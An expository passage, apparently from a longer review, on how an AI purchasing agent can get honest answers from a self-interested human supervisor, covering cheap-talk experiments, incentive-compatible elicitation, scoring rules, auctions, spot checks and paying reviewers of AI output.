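About 0.8% of the time, the mediator recommends $100 whatever the supervisor reported. The agent follows this recommendation because the right limit, given that recommendation, is $100 on average. Without the noise, the agent would know that a recommendation of $100 meant the right limit was below $40, and would set $20. A supervisor who wants at least $100 would then avoid that message. The noise thus allows three honest messages instead of two, but the gain is again less than 3%. Whether the organisation will commit to letting the supervisor choose matters far more.

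### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory with pairs of people. The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, while senders earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded it by d. The table gives the most the sender can reveal in any equilibrium and the correlation this would produce between the true number and the receiver's choice.

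| d | Most the sender can reveal | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | Whether the number is below 5 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Whether the number is 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 |

As the theory predicts, when d was larger, senders revealed less and receivers relied less on what they heard. Average earnings also came very close to the predictions. But senders consistently revealed more, and receivers believed more, than any equilibrium allows, which Cai and Wang call *overcommunication*.

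When d was 4, for instance, the messages should have been meaningless. But 44% of the senders who said "5" had seen a 1, and only 5% had seen a 9. The average number they had seen was 3.25, but it would have been 5 if the message had meant nothing. Most of these senders were exaggerating, but they did so consistently enough that the receiver could learn from the message.

Cai and Wang found about three-quarters of the participants consistent enough to classify. Some senders always told the truth, while others named the number they wanted the receiver to choose. Some receivers believed what they heard, and others subtracted d. Receivers made mistakes when they subtracted d from a truthful report or believed an exaggerated one. According to Cai and Wang, such mismatches offset the gains from extra honesty, which would explain why earnings were close to the predictions although behaviour was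 not.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among participants in Taiwan. It is less certain whether overcommunication lasts. Cai and Wang saw no clear change over 31 rounds, but in Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, exaggeration increased over time. In that study, two senders who did not know each other's preferences competed to influence one receiver.

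People may tell the truth because they dislike lying, or because of how they expect the listener to react. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested these two explanations against each other. In their main game, a sender knew whether a colour was blue or green, and the receiver chose between three actions.

| Receiver's action | Payoffs if the colour is blue | Payoffs if the colour is green |
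|---|---|---|
| X | Sender 80, receiver 80 | Sender 30, receiver 10 |
| Y | Sender 10, receiver 10 | Sender 10, receiver 80 |
| Z | 50 each | 50 each |

A receiver who trusts the sender chooses X after hearing "blue" and Y after hearing "green", so a sender who has seen green does better by saying "blue". In equilibrium, the receiver therefore ignores the message and chooses Z.

Participants also played a game about their intentions and completed a task in which they reported private information without an opponent. In the two games, they worked in teams of two and exchanged advice on how to play, from which the researchers learned what each team expected of its opponents. In the blue and green game, senders again told the truth more than the theory predicts, and the vast majority of the time this was the most profitable choice given what they believed about the receiver. For example, a sender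 who has seen green and expects the receiver to assume the opposite of every message earns 30 by saying "green" and 10 by saying "blue".

Participants' honesty in the task without an opponent barely predicted their honesty in the games. The researchers also told participants whether the current round would count towards their opponent's pay. This made no detectable difference, so concern for the opponent does not seem to explain the truthful messages either.

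An agent may therefore learn more from a real supervisor than it would in the two-message equilibrium. To do so, it needs an answer model that allows for several types of supervisor, such as truth-tellers and people who add $100. But the mix of types may change. If honesty depends on how people think the listener will react, a supervisor who discovers that the agent subtracts $100 may start to add more. Testing a supervisor's honesty on a matter where the agent's reaction is irrelevant may therefore be a poor way to predict how they will answer questions about the limit.

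### Designing the exchange for a biased expert

Some researchers look for better ways to question a biased expert while the asker keeps control of the decision. One approach is to limit what the expert knows. Suppose the supervisor learns about spending only from a report that the organisation prepares, and this report shows only which of four $250 bands contains the right limit. If the report shows the band from $250 to $500, the supervisor expects a right limit of $375 and wants $475. Telling the truth gets them $375, which is $100 too low for them. Claiming the next band up gets them $625, which is $150 too high, so they tell the truth.

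With four honest messages, the loss is 0.25²/12, or about 0.005, which is lower than the loss from trusting a fully informed supervisor up to the $900 cap. The method does not work with someone who has handled the orders for years and already knows the right limit. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, 2024) provides efficient algorithms for calculating how much the expert should know when the decision has two options.

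*Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* extends this approach to several rounds. In each round, the asker chooses a test, the expert privately sees the result and reports it, and the asker uses the report to choose the next test. The paper constructs a sequence of tests that gives the expert a reason to report truthfully in every round. Within part of the range, the asker can learn the answer as precisely as it likes. A purchasing agent could do something similar if it chose which records the supervisor looked up next and the supervisor had no other source of information.

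The asker can also choose to see only a noisy version of the expert's message, as with the noisy mediator, so that the expert has less reason to fear how the asker will use it. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2019) shows that, under broad conditions, this serves the asker as well as committing in advance to a rule for how to act. Those conditions cannot hold in the purchasing example, because the loss there is 0.03 with the best possible noise but 0.0087 with the best rule.

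Another option is to change what becomes public before the agent asks. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) considers cases where neither side initially knows how far their interests will differ. The asker can gain from public news that sometimes reduces the conflict and sometimes increases it, even though the average stays the same.

For example, the organisation may be about to announce a new approval procedure that has a 1/3 chance of removing the supervisor's bias and a 2/3 chance of leaving a bias of $150, for an average of $100. If the agent asks before the announcement, the supervisor answers like someone with a $100 bias and the loss is 0.031. If the agent waits, the loss is either zero or 0.043, for an average of 0.029. Waiting can also increase the loss. If there is instead a 60% chance of no bias and a 40% chance of a $250 bias, the average bias is still $100,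 but the average loss after the announcement is 0.033.

Asking for a comparison can work even when the bias is too large for any of these methods. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and this information raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

The purchasing agent could use the same idea if it had to set separate limits for office supplies and machine parts, each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000. It asks which limit should be higher, then sets that one at $667 and the other at $333. Even a supervisor who wants both limits $400 too high will answer honestly, because a false answer would give the higher limit to the category where they want the lower one. The average loss per limit falls from 0.083 to 0.056. This requires the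 supervisor to have the same bias for both categories, and the agent still does not learn whether both limits should be high or both low.

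## Choosing questions so that lying does not pay

When an agent bases each question on earlier answers, people can lie early to get later questions that are more profitable to answer. A fixed questionnaire does not give them this reason to lie. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, study this motive in economics experiments, where researchers pay participants according to their answers. They look for *incentive compatible* procedures, in which answering truthfully is the participant's best strategy.

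### How a false answer can lead to a better question

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a participant thinks it is to rain tomorrow. The participant actually believes the chance is 0.3. The experimenter sells rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay $1 if it does not. In each of two rounds the participant has $1 to spend, and afterwards one round, picked at random, counts for real money.

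In the first round, both kinds of ticket cost $1. If the participant buys a dry ticket, the experimenter concludes that they think dry weather is more likely than rain. To find out how much more likely, the experimenter raises the price of dry tickets to $1.33 and lowers the price of rain tickets to $0.67. If the participant buys a rain ticket instead, the experimenter changes the prices the other way.

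| | First round | Second round | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 dry ticket, worth $0.70 | 0.75 dry tickets, worth $0.525 | $0.6125 |
| Manipulative | 1 rain ticket, worth $0.30 | 1.5 dry tickets, worth $1.05 | $0.675 |

The manipulative participant accepts a bad ticket in the first round to make the good tickets cheap in the second. The experimenter then wrongly concludes that the participant puts the chance of rain between 1/2 and 2/3. If only the second round counted, the lie would double the participant's earnings. If either round might count, someone who put the chance of rain at 0.1 would do better to answer truthfully, because they would lose too much on the bad ticket.

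If both sets of prices were fixed in advance, nobody would gain by buying the wrong ticket. The participant does not care what the experimenter concludes, so the motive to lie comes entirely from combining payment with adaptive questions. The supervisor who avoided a review of late orders by saying that deliveries were on time had a similar motive, but wanted to save time rather than earn money. An agent that chooses questions by expected information gain can be manipulated in the same way.

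### Correcting a predictable lie

Economists often measure people's attitudes to risk with a *multiple price list*. Suppose a lottery ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. The experimenter offers a choice between the ticket and 10 cents, then between the ticket and 20 cents, and so on up to $1. The amount at which the participant switches to cash shows what the ticket is worth to them. An adaptive experimenter saves time by stopping there and pays out a randomly selected choice from those made so far.

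A participant who values the ticket at 50 cents has a reason to wait. Taking the 50 cents would give them something worth 50 cents whichever choice counts. If they wait and take 60 cents, they may get 60 cents and otherwise still get the ticket. If x_t is the amount at which they stop, p_t the chance that this last choice counts, and u their utility, then

expected utility = p_t × u(x_t) + (1 − p_t) × u(ticket)

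The experimenter can correct for this lie if it is predictable. Echenique and Prasad prove that if p_t falls steeply enough from one step to the next, a participant whose true value is on the list stops exactly one step too late, so the experimenter can subtract one step. If the true value lies between two amounts on the list, the corrected figure is within one step of it.

This condition is hard to meet in practice. If all the choices made so far are equally likely to count, the participant gains an average of 1.7 cents by waiting for 60 cents, but 5 cents by waiting for $1. Anyone who values money in proportion to its amount would wait until the end of the list, and the experimenter would learn nothing. In this example, cutting p_t to a third of its previous value at each step would be enough to make the participant stop at 60 cents. The general proof covers people with different attitudes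 to risk, and for a list of ten amounts it requires p_t to fall to less than a twentieth of its previous value at each step. A choice made at 60 cents would then have less than one chance in three million of counting, too small a chance to motivate a participant.

Subtracting a known exaggeration works here because the participant's pay depends on their choices, not on what the experimenter concludes from them. It failed with the purchasing supervisor, who would have responded by exaggerating more.

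### Paying only for the final answer

Binary search would take fewer questions, but participants can easily exploit it if they are paid for one of their choices, picked at random. Suppose the lottery pays $0 or $8, the participant values a ticket at $3, and the possible cash offers are $1 to $7.

| Participant answers as if the ticket were worth | Cash offers | Participant's choices | Average value |
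|---|---|---|---|
| $3 (the truth) | $4, $2, $3 | $4, ticket, $3 | $3.33 |
| $5 | $4, $6, $5 | Ticket, $6, $5 | $4.67 |

By refusing $4, the participant brings the experimenter to offer $6 and $5.

Echenique and Prasad solve this by making the payment depend only on where the search ends. If it ends at x_t, the participant receives x_t with probability p_t and the ticket otherwise, as with the rising list, so the same theorem applies. The participant still overstates by one step, and the experimenter still corrects for this to recover the true answer.

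The number of questions is now proportional to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the largest acceptable error. To find a value between $0 and $1,000 to within $1, the experimenter can use steps of 50 cents. A rising list could then take 2,000 questions, while halving takes 11. However, finer steps require the payment probabilities to fall even more steeply.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

The agent sometimes needs a probability, such as the chance that the main supplier will deliver late next month. A *scoring rule* sets a forecaster's payment based on the probability they report and what then happens. It is *proper* if reporting their true belief maximizes the forecaster's expected payment, and *strictly proper* if no other report does.

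The quadratic rule is strictly proper. If the forecaster reports r, it pays

1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens

1 − r² if it does not

For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = p. A supervisor who believes the chance of a late delivery is 0.3 expects 0.79 from reporting 0.3 and 0.75 from reporting 0.5.

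### Learning beliefs from comparisons

Echenique and Prasad's main algorithm learns the probabilities a person assigns to n possible outcomes using only the person's choices between pairs of reward schemes.

A simple version would use bisection to find the participant's probability for each outcome, then pay out their last choice. Suppose the last outcome is rain, and the possible cash offers are 12.5 cents, 25 cents and so on up to 87.5 cents. A participant who thinks the chance of rain is 0.3 should prefer 50 cents to a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If they answer honestly, the last offer is 37.5 cents, and they take it. If they claim to prefer the ticket to 50 cents and then to 75 cents, the last offer is 87.5 cents. Almost everyone gains from this lie, whatever they believe, so the experimenter cannot infer their beliefs from their answers. Searching the outcomes in a random order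 does not help, because the participant can wait to see which one comes last.

The algorithm avoids this by building its reward schemes from the *spherical scoring rule*. If a person's probabilities are β₁ to β_n, the scheme for those probabilities pays

β_i / √(β₁² + … + β_n²)

if outcome i occurs. A person with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 expects 0.762 from the scheme for those beliefs and 0.749 from the scheme for 0.4 and 0.6. Of any two such schemes, people prefer the one that is closer to the scheme for their own beliefs. The algorithm uses this as follows:

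1. It starts with every possible set of probabilities as a candidate.
2. It picks a random cut through the remaining candidates, then two candidates whose reward schemes are mirror images across the cut.
3. It asks which of the two schemes the person prefers and discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.
4. After enough rounds, it pays the person according to the scheme they chose last.

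If the person answers honestly, the last two schemes are both very close to the one for their true beliefs, which gives them the highest reward. Lying leads to schemes for other beliefs, which are worth less to them. The algorithm still adapts its questions to the answers, but the person can't gain much by lying to change which questions it asks.

The number of questions grows in proportion to

n^(3/2) × log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

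Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the probabilities, and τ is the largest gain from lying that the experimenter will tolerate. The simple search needs a number of questions proportional to n log(n/ε). Echenique and Prasad describe the difference as minor, but their formulas imply that discouraging lies multiplies the number of questions by about √n log n, a factor that grows with the number of outcomes.

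### What "cannot gain more than τ" guarantees

The guarantee is that, with high probability, the person can't earn more than τ above what honest answers would earn. If the reward schemes pay up to $100 and τ is 0.0001 of that, a liar can gain at most one cent. Lying may still earn a small profit, so the guarantee does not by itself show that people will tell the truth.

Echenique and Prasad address this with a second result. If the algorithm runs somewhat longer, then with high probability any lie that would make its conclusion wrong by more than ε earns the person less than answering honestly. Someone who wants the highest payment will therefore give answers that bring the algorithm within ε of their true beliefs.

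Both results assume that the person cares only about the payment. With rewards of up to $100, someone with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 loses only about $1.27 by answering as if those beliefs were 0.4 and 0.6. A supervisor who would gain more than that from the agent's mistake has a reason to lie.

### When the supervisor has a stake in the forecast

Suppose that the supervisor receives the quadratic payment and also gains k for each unit of reported probability, because a higher probability makes the agent set a higher limit. The supervisor now chooses r to maximise

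−(r − p)² + kr

The best report is p + k/2, capped at 1. If the organisation multiplies the quadratic payment by M, the best report becomes p + k/(2M). The table shows the effect for a supervisor who believes the probability is 0.3 and gains $1 for each percentage point, so k is $100.

| M | Best report | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.80 | $54 |
| $1,000 | 0.35 | $788 |
| $5,000 | 0.31 | $3,950 |

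To keep the distortion at one percentage point, M has to be 50 times k, so the cost of getting nearly honest answers grows in proportion to the outside stake.

If k is known, the agent can do this more easily by subtracting k/(2M) from the report. The supervisor has no reason to respond by exaggerating more, because each further point still brings the same gain and an increasing penalty. The correction requires M to be large enough to keep reports below 1, since the agent cannot recover the supervisor's belief from a report of 1.

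Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers forecasters who care about the decision their forecast informs. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and rent a banquet hall otherwise. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes a *compensation rule*, which pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever they gain from the mayor's decision. He proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

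For example, suppose the purchasing agent will raise the limit if the supervisor reports at least a 50% chance of a busy month, and the higher limit is worth $50 to the supervisor. A supervisor who believes the chance is 30% would lose 0.04M by reporting 50%, so a plain quadratic rule needs an M of at least $1,250 to keep them honest. With a compensation rule, the organisation deducts $50 whenever the limit goes up, so even a small M makes honesty optimal.

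The supervisor must still be willing to answer. If they expect the agent to raise the limit anyway, they will stay silent unless they expect an honest answer to bring them at least $50 in total, which requires an M of about $67. Boutilier notes that an employer may be able to require a forecast from an unwilling employee. He also recommends asking people whose interests are close to the decision-maker's or who have little stake in the decision.

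The deduction depends on knowing the supervisor's stake. If the organisation knows each gain only to within a range of width δ, and always uses the midpoint, the supervisor can gain at most δ by lying. If δ is $20 and M is $1,000, the report can be wrong by at most √(20/1,000), or about 0.14. Boutilier also shows that the temptation to lie is greatest when the true probability is close to the decision threshold. The decision-maker loses little in that case, because the two decisions are almost equally good.

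A supervisor may also be able to influence the event they are predicting. One who is paid for predicting late deliveries could make a prediction come true by deliberately not confirming an order. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) examines when researchers can reward people for reporting their beliefs about the results of their own choices without changing those choices. No payment rule can do this when someone taking a test that rewards each correct answer is asked, "How likely are you to score at least z?"

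### Auctions that ask questions

For more than twenty years, auction researchers have studied how to ask adaptive questions of people with conflicting interests. In a *combinatorial auction*, bidders can bid on bundles of items, because an item's value may depend on what else they get. A left shoe, for example, is worth little without the right one. The usual goal is to find the allocation that the bidders value most in total.

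There are 2^n − 1 possible bundles of n items, too many for bidders to report a value for each, so the auctioneer asks about a few at a time. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, point out that a *value query*, which asks what a bundle is worth to a bidder, is a membership query in Angluin's sense. A *demand query* gives a price for each item and asks which bundle the bidder would buy. The auctioneer needs to learn only enough to choose an allocation. If a collector would pay $100 for a complete set but at most $50 for part of it, and the only rival would pay at most $50 for everything, the collector should get the set, and the auctioneer doesn't need to ask about smaller bundles.

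The auctioneer can give bidders an incentive to be honest by using *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) payments, which charge each bidder for the loss they cause the others. The following values come from *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Brero, Lubin and Seuken, 2019).

| | Item A | Item B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Bidder 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total of 3. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have both items, worth 2, instead of B, worth 1. Bidder 1 therefore pays 1 and has a net gain of 1. In general, a bidder's net gain is the total value of the allocation minus what the others would have had without that bidder. A bidder cannot change the second amount, so they do best when the auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total. Honest answers help the auctioneer find it.

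Blum and colleagues explain that truthful answers to adaptive questions then form an *ex post equilibrium*, meaning that if the other bidders answer truthfully, no bidder can gain by lying, whatever the others' values are. To calculate the payments, the auctioneer must also find the best allocation with each bidder left out in turn, which adds k problems for k bidders. The algorithm in Conen and Sandholm's *Partial-Revelation VCG Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions* (2002) finds the payments without any extra questions.

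Answering truthfully may no longer be a bidder's best strategy if other bidders are not truthful, especially if the questions reveal earlier answers. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, give an example in which bidders bid publicly in turn for one item, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the first bidder, and the others plan to bid 9 if they see a bid of 10 and nothing otherwise. The first bidder does better by bidding 11 and getting the item free. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that making honesty the best strategy regardless of what others do can require exponentially more communication than an ex post equilibrium, even in some markets where finding the best allocation is easy.

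### Lying to get the right question

The VCG argument also requires the auctioneer to find the best allocation, which may take too many questions in a large auction. Brero and colleagues therefore limit the number of questions and train a program to predict each bidder's values for the bundles they weren't asked about. In every round, they use these predictions to find the allocation that looks best, then ask each bidder about the bundle they would get.

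Limiting the number of questions gives bidders a reason to lie to influence which ones come next. Suppose the auction in the example can ask each bidder about only two bundles, and the first question to bidder 1 is about B. If bidder 1 honestly answers 1.1, the program predicts that A is worth nothing to them and asks about both items together. Bidder 1 then gets B, pays 1 and gains 0.1. If bidder 1 says 0.9, the program asks about A next, and bidder 1 gets A, pays 1 and gains 1. The lie also raises the total value from 2.1 to 3, because it leads the program to ask about A, which it should have done anyway.

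Brero and colleagues remove this motive by letting bidders volunteer the values of some bundles at the start, so bidder 1 can report that A is worth 2. They also make steering harder by choosing the opening questions at random, hiding bidders' questions and answers from each other, and shuffling the order of each round's questions. The final allocation and payments depend only on reported values, not on the program's predictions.

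They prove that truthful answers are an ex post equilibrium if a bidder's answers do not affect how well the others would do without that bidder, and if the auction finds the best allocation when everyone is truthful. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, but none of the lies they tried in simulations raised a bidder's gain. In their largest test, with 98 items, 10 bidders and 500 questions per bidder, the auction achieved 96.4% of the highest possible total value, compared with 94.2% for the format that many governments use to sell radio frequencies.

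Newer work has mainly reduced the number of questions. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, start with demand queries, which are easier for bidders to answer, and then switch to value queries. Compared with earlier auctions, this reduced the lost value by up to a factor of ten and required up to 58% fewer questions. They prove that demand queries alone sometimes cannot secure much more than half of the possible value. Bidders can still gain by lying in the value-query stage, and truthful answers are again an equilibrium only under two extra assumptions.

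*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to question bidders in ordinary language. Its best design reached a near-optimal allocation with a fifth of the questions a classical method needed. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a program in advance to choose the prices for each round. A standard statistical method used 300 to 900 times as much computation during the auction but often needed fewer questions. Fewer rounds would save bidders a lot of work in cases like Canada's 2014 auction of radio frequencies, which took 108 rounds over 22 business days.

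These savings do not show that people will answer more honestly. An auctioneer who relies more on predictions has to ensure that bidders cannot exploit them by answering falsely. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) follows the same rule as Brero and colleagues, in a market where financial institutions trade with each other. A trained model chooses the questions, but the final allocation depends only on the participants' reports.

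### What an AI agent can use

An AI agent usually cannot pay its supervisor, so M in the quadratic rule is zero and nothing offsets k. Echenique and Prasad's participants care about the payment, whereas most supervisors care about the conclusion instead. Echenique and Prasad's algorithms therefore do not make a supervisor honest if that supervisor has an interest in what the limit is.

An organisation could pay the supervisor on the agent's behalf, for instance with a bonus for accurate forecasts. This would work for questions about late deliveries, because everyone will know within a month whether the supplier was late. Questions about the right spending limit would require someone to audit past orders to establish what the limit should have been.

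Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments need several people with competing claims, because each person's charge depends on the others' answers. Someone with no rivals would pay nothing. Departments that share a purchasing budget could use VCG payments, with each department paying from its own funds, as long as their supervisors care about those funds.

The agent can also use the decision itself as the reward. Echenique and Prasad describe a method for people who always prefer outcomes closer to their ideal. With the eight possible limits, the agent would ask the supervisor to choose between $100 and $200, then between the chosen limit and $300, and so on, and adopt the final choice. The supervisor cannot gain by lying, and honest answers would lead to $500. This amounts to letting the supervisor set the limit, because the agent learns which limit the supervisor wants, not which one is right.

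Steering also requires the supervisor to predict the agent's questions. Economists conventionally tell participants how an experiment works, but a supervisor rarely knows how an agent chooses its questions. If the agent is a language model without an explicit rule, its developer may not know either. Boutilier shows that hiding how a decision depends on the forecast weakens the motive to lie but does not remove it. A supervisor who works with an agent every day can still learn that admitting to late deliveries leads to an hour of further questions. Secrecy also makes lies harder to correct for, because the agent would have to know how the supervisor thinks it chooses its questions.

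A builder can remove the motive to steer later questions, without paying anyone, by fixing the list of questions in advance. If the agent reviews late orders even when the supervisor says deliveries are on time, the supervisor can't avoid the review by lying. A fixed list can take longer, for example if the agent asks about all seven boundaries between the eight possible limits. But three fixed questions are enough if the agent uses the first three from the search that allowed for one lie. Each of those asks whether the right limit is in a particular group of four. A supervisor who wants $500 can still answer as if $500 were right, because a fixed list removes only the reason to influence later questions.

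The agent can also invite the supervisor to raise anything relevant before it begins, as Brero and colleagues do with bidders. A supervisor who wants the agent to look at the main supplier can then mention the supplier directly instead of exaggerating a price problem. This does not help when the supervisor wants to keep the agent away from a subject.

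## Checking answers and paying for effort

An organisation can usually check some of a supervisor's answers but rarely all of them. Finding out how reliable a supplier is, for example, may take a morning of phone calls. An agent that can make only a few checks has to decide which claims to check and how to act on what it finds.

### One claim to check

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. In one example, a job applicant describes his work in two earlier jobs, and the prospective employer has time to interview only one of his former employers thoroughly.

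The purchasing agent faces this problem if the supervisor asks it to approve a new supplier. Suppose the supplier has a price score and a reliability score, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and deserves approval only if the scores add up to at least 1. The supervisor knows both scores but wants the supplier approved regardless of them, because a friend owns it.

An agent that ignores the supervisor can check the price score and approve the supplier if that score is at least 1/2. This decision is wrong with probability 1/4. The agent does better if it lets the supervisor choose which score it checks and approves the supplier if that score is at least 2/3. The probability of error then falls to 1/6.

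| Scores | Right decision | Agent's decision | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 2/3, total at least 1 | Approve | Reject | 1/18 |
| Price at least 2/3, total below 1 | Reject | Approve | 1/18 |
| Reliability at least 2/3, total below 1 | Reject | Approve | 1/18 |

With a threshold of 1/2, the agent would approve every deserving supplier, but also so many undeserving ones that the error rate would return to 1/4. The agent trusts nothing the supervisor says, but the supervisor's choice is still useful because it directs the only check to the supplier's better score.

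Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can have an error probability below 1/6. They compare a deserving supplier with two undeserving ones, the first with the same price score and the second with the same reliability score. If the supervisor describes the deserving supplier, a check on price cannot distinguish it from the first undeserving supplier, and a check on reliability cannot distinguish it from the second. Under any rule, the error probabilities for these three suppliers therefore add up to at least 1. Applying this to the whole range of scores gives the minimum of 1/6.

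### Checking at random

The agent could instead ask for both scores, toss a coin to decide which to check, and approve the supplier if the supervisor reported that score correctly. The error rate here is still 1/4, because a supervisor with an undeserving supplier overstates only one score and succeeds half the time.

A coin toss does help in other cases. Suppose there are three requirements, a supplier is equally likely to meet or fail each, and it deserves approval if it meets at least two. The agent asks the supervisor to name two that the supplier meets, and checks one of them at random. The agent errs only on suppliers that meet exactly one requirement. These make up three of the eight combinations and are wrongly approved half the time, so the error rate is 3/16, or about 19%. Without a coin toss, the best rule is to approve any supplier that the supervisor can show meets at least one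 of two fixed requirements, such as price and reliability. This rule is wrong for two of the eight combinations, or 25%.

Random checks also help when one fact means little without the other. For example, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. If the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misdescribe at least one testimony, and a judge who tosses a coin to choose which witness to investigate will discover this at least half the time. If each witness is equally likely to give any of ten accounts, the judge errs in 5% of cases when choosing by coin toss and in at least 9% otherwise.

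When there are two facts, the listener never needs randomization more complicated than a fair coin, and the best rule errs at most a third of the time. The listener has no reason to abandon this rule after hearing the speaker, if the speaker responds to it in the way the proof describes. A builder therefore doesn't need to bind the agent to it in advance, as they would with the rule of adopting whatever limit a biased supervisor reports.

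Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the listener cannot punish lies. If the organisation can, random checks deter lying more effectively. A supervisor with a 1/2 chance of being caught gains nothing on average from a false request if the penalty is at least as large as the value of approval.

### A supervisor who approves everything

An agent often suggests an answer and asks the supervisor to confirm it. The supervisor can save effort by approving every suggestion, and the better the agent is, the less often this causes a visible mistake.

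Sometimes even a conscientious reviewer should not check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares the time spent looking for an error with the time saved by finding it. If looking for an error takes five minutes on average, correcting it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600 minutes later, checking is worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the AI's drafts contain an error. Lijo's reviewer counts all the time lost to a missed error, whoever loses it. A supervisor who counted only their own share, say 60 minutes, would check only if more than 10% of drafts contained an error.

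A reviewer's effort also depends on how reliable they think the AI is. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, so the result is only indirect evidence about people. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true error rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. In the model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to stay attentive as AI improves, so a better AI can produce worse results when paired with a human reviewer. Vishnoi and colleagues (2026) show that tiny differences in workers' ability to verify AI output can lead to very different behaviour, so one supervisor may check carefully while another of almost equal skill approves everything.

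### Why pay for correct answers stops working

The organisation could pay the supervisor for each correct answer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to a much wider range of payment rules.

In their model, the AI's suggestion is wrong with probability p. The supervisor chooses an effort level between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, an effort of e catches an error with probability e and costs the supervisor e²/2, here in dollars. The final answer is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the supervisor misses it. If each correct answer earns R, the supervisor's expected gain is

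R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

This is highest when e = Rp. To obtain an effort of 0.5, the organisation must therefore set R at 0.5/p.

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct answer | Average pay with no effort | Average pay with an effort of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $5 | $4.50 | $4.75 |
| 0.01 | $50 | $49.50 | $49.75 |
| 0.001 | $500 | $499.50 | $499.75 |

In every row, the effort raises the supervisor's pay by 25 cents and costs them 12.5 cents. The rest of what the organisation pays rewards the supervisor for answers the AI would have got right anyway. Random spot checks do not lower this bill, because an organisation that checks one answer in ten has to pay ten times as much for each correct answer it finds.

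Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises by a fixed amount per correct answer, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For any other rule based on accuracy, they give a lower bound if the worker values money in proportion to its amount. This bound is proportional to log(1/p), which grows more slowly but still without limit as p approaches 0.

These results depend on two assumptions. One is that pay can never be negative. A $50 fine for each wrong answer would motivate the supervisor as well as a $50 reward for each correct one, and with an error rate of 0.01 the supervisor would lose only 25 cents per answer on average. The organisation would have to raise their basic pay slightly to compensate, but few employees would accept such a contract.

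The proof for other payment rules also assumes that one rule must work for every error rate. An organisation that knows the error rate can avoid the growing cost by paying by the batch. With p = 0.01, it could pay about $82 for each batch of 100 answers that are all correct. The supervisor would again choose an effort of 0.5, at an average cost of about 50 cents per answer. However, the organisation would have to verify all 100 answers, and a supervisor who made the intended effort would still lose the bonus 39% of the time.

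According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, organisations may also respond to the paradox by delaying their use of advanced AI, relying on it without human review, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps reviewers alert. They may benefit from an AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, because reviewers then know where to look.

### Test items with known answers

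Yin and colleagues propose *sentinel tasks*, in which the AI deliberately makes a wrong suggestion and the organisation already knows the right answer. A random share ρ of all tasks are sentinels, and the supervisor earns a bonus b for each one they correct. Their expected gain per task is then

ρ × b × e − e²/2

The supervisor does best by choosing an effort of ρb, whatever the AI's error rate. If one task in ten is a sentinel (ρ = 0.1) and the bonus is $5 (b = 5), the supervisor chooses an effort of 0.5. They catch half of the sentinels, so the bonuses cost an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × $5, or 25 cents per task. The organisation also has to pay for preparing the sentinels.

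The purchasing agent could use this method when it asks how late each of 60 products can arrive. It would suggest an answer for each product, including about six false answers for products whose right answer the warehouse has already worked out. A supervisor who approves all 60 suggestions earns no bonus, while one who makes an effort of 0.5 earns about $15.

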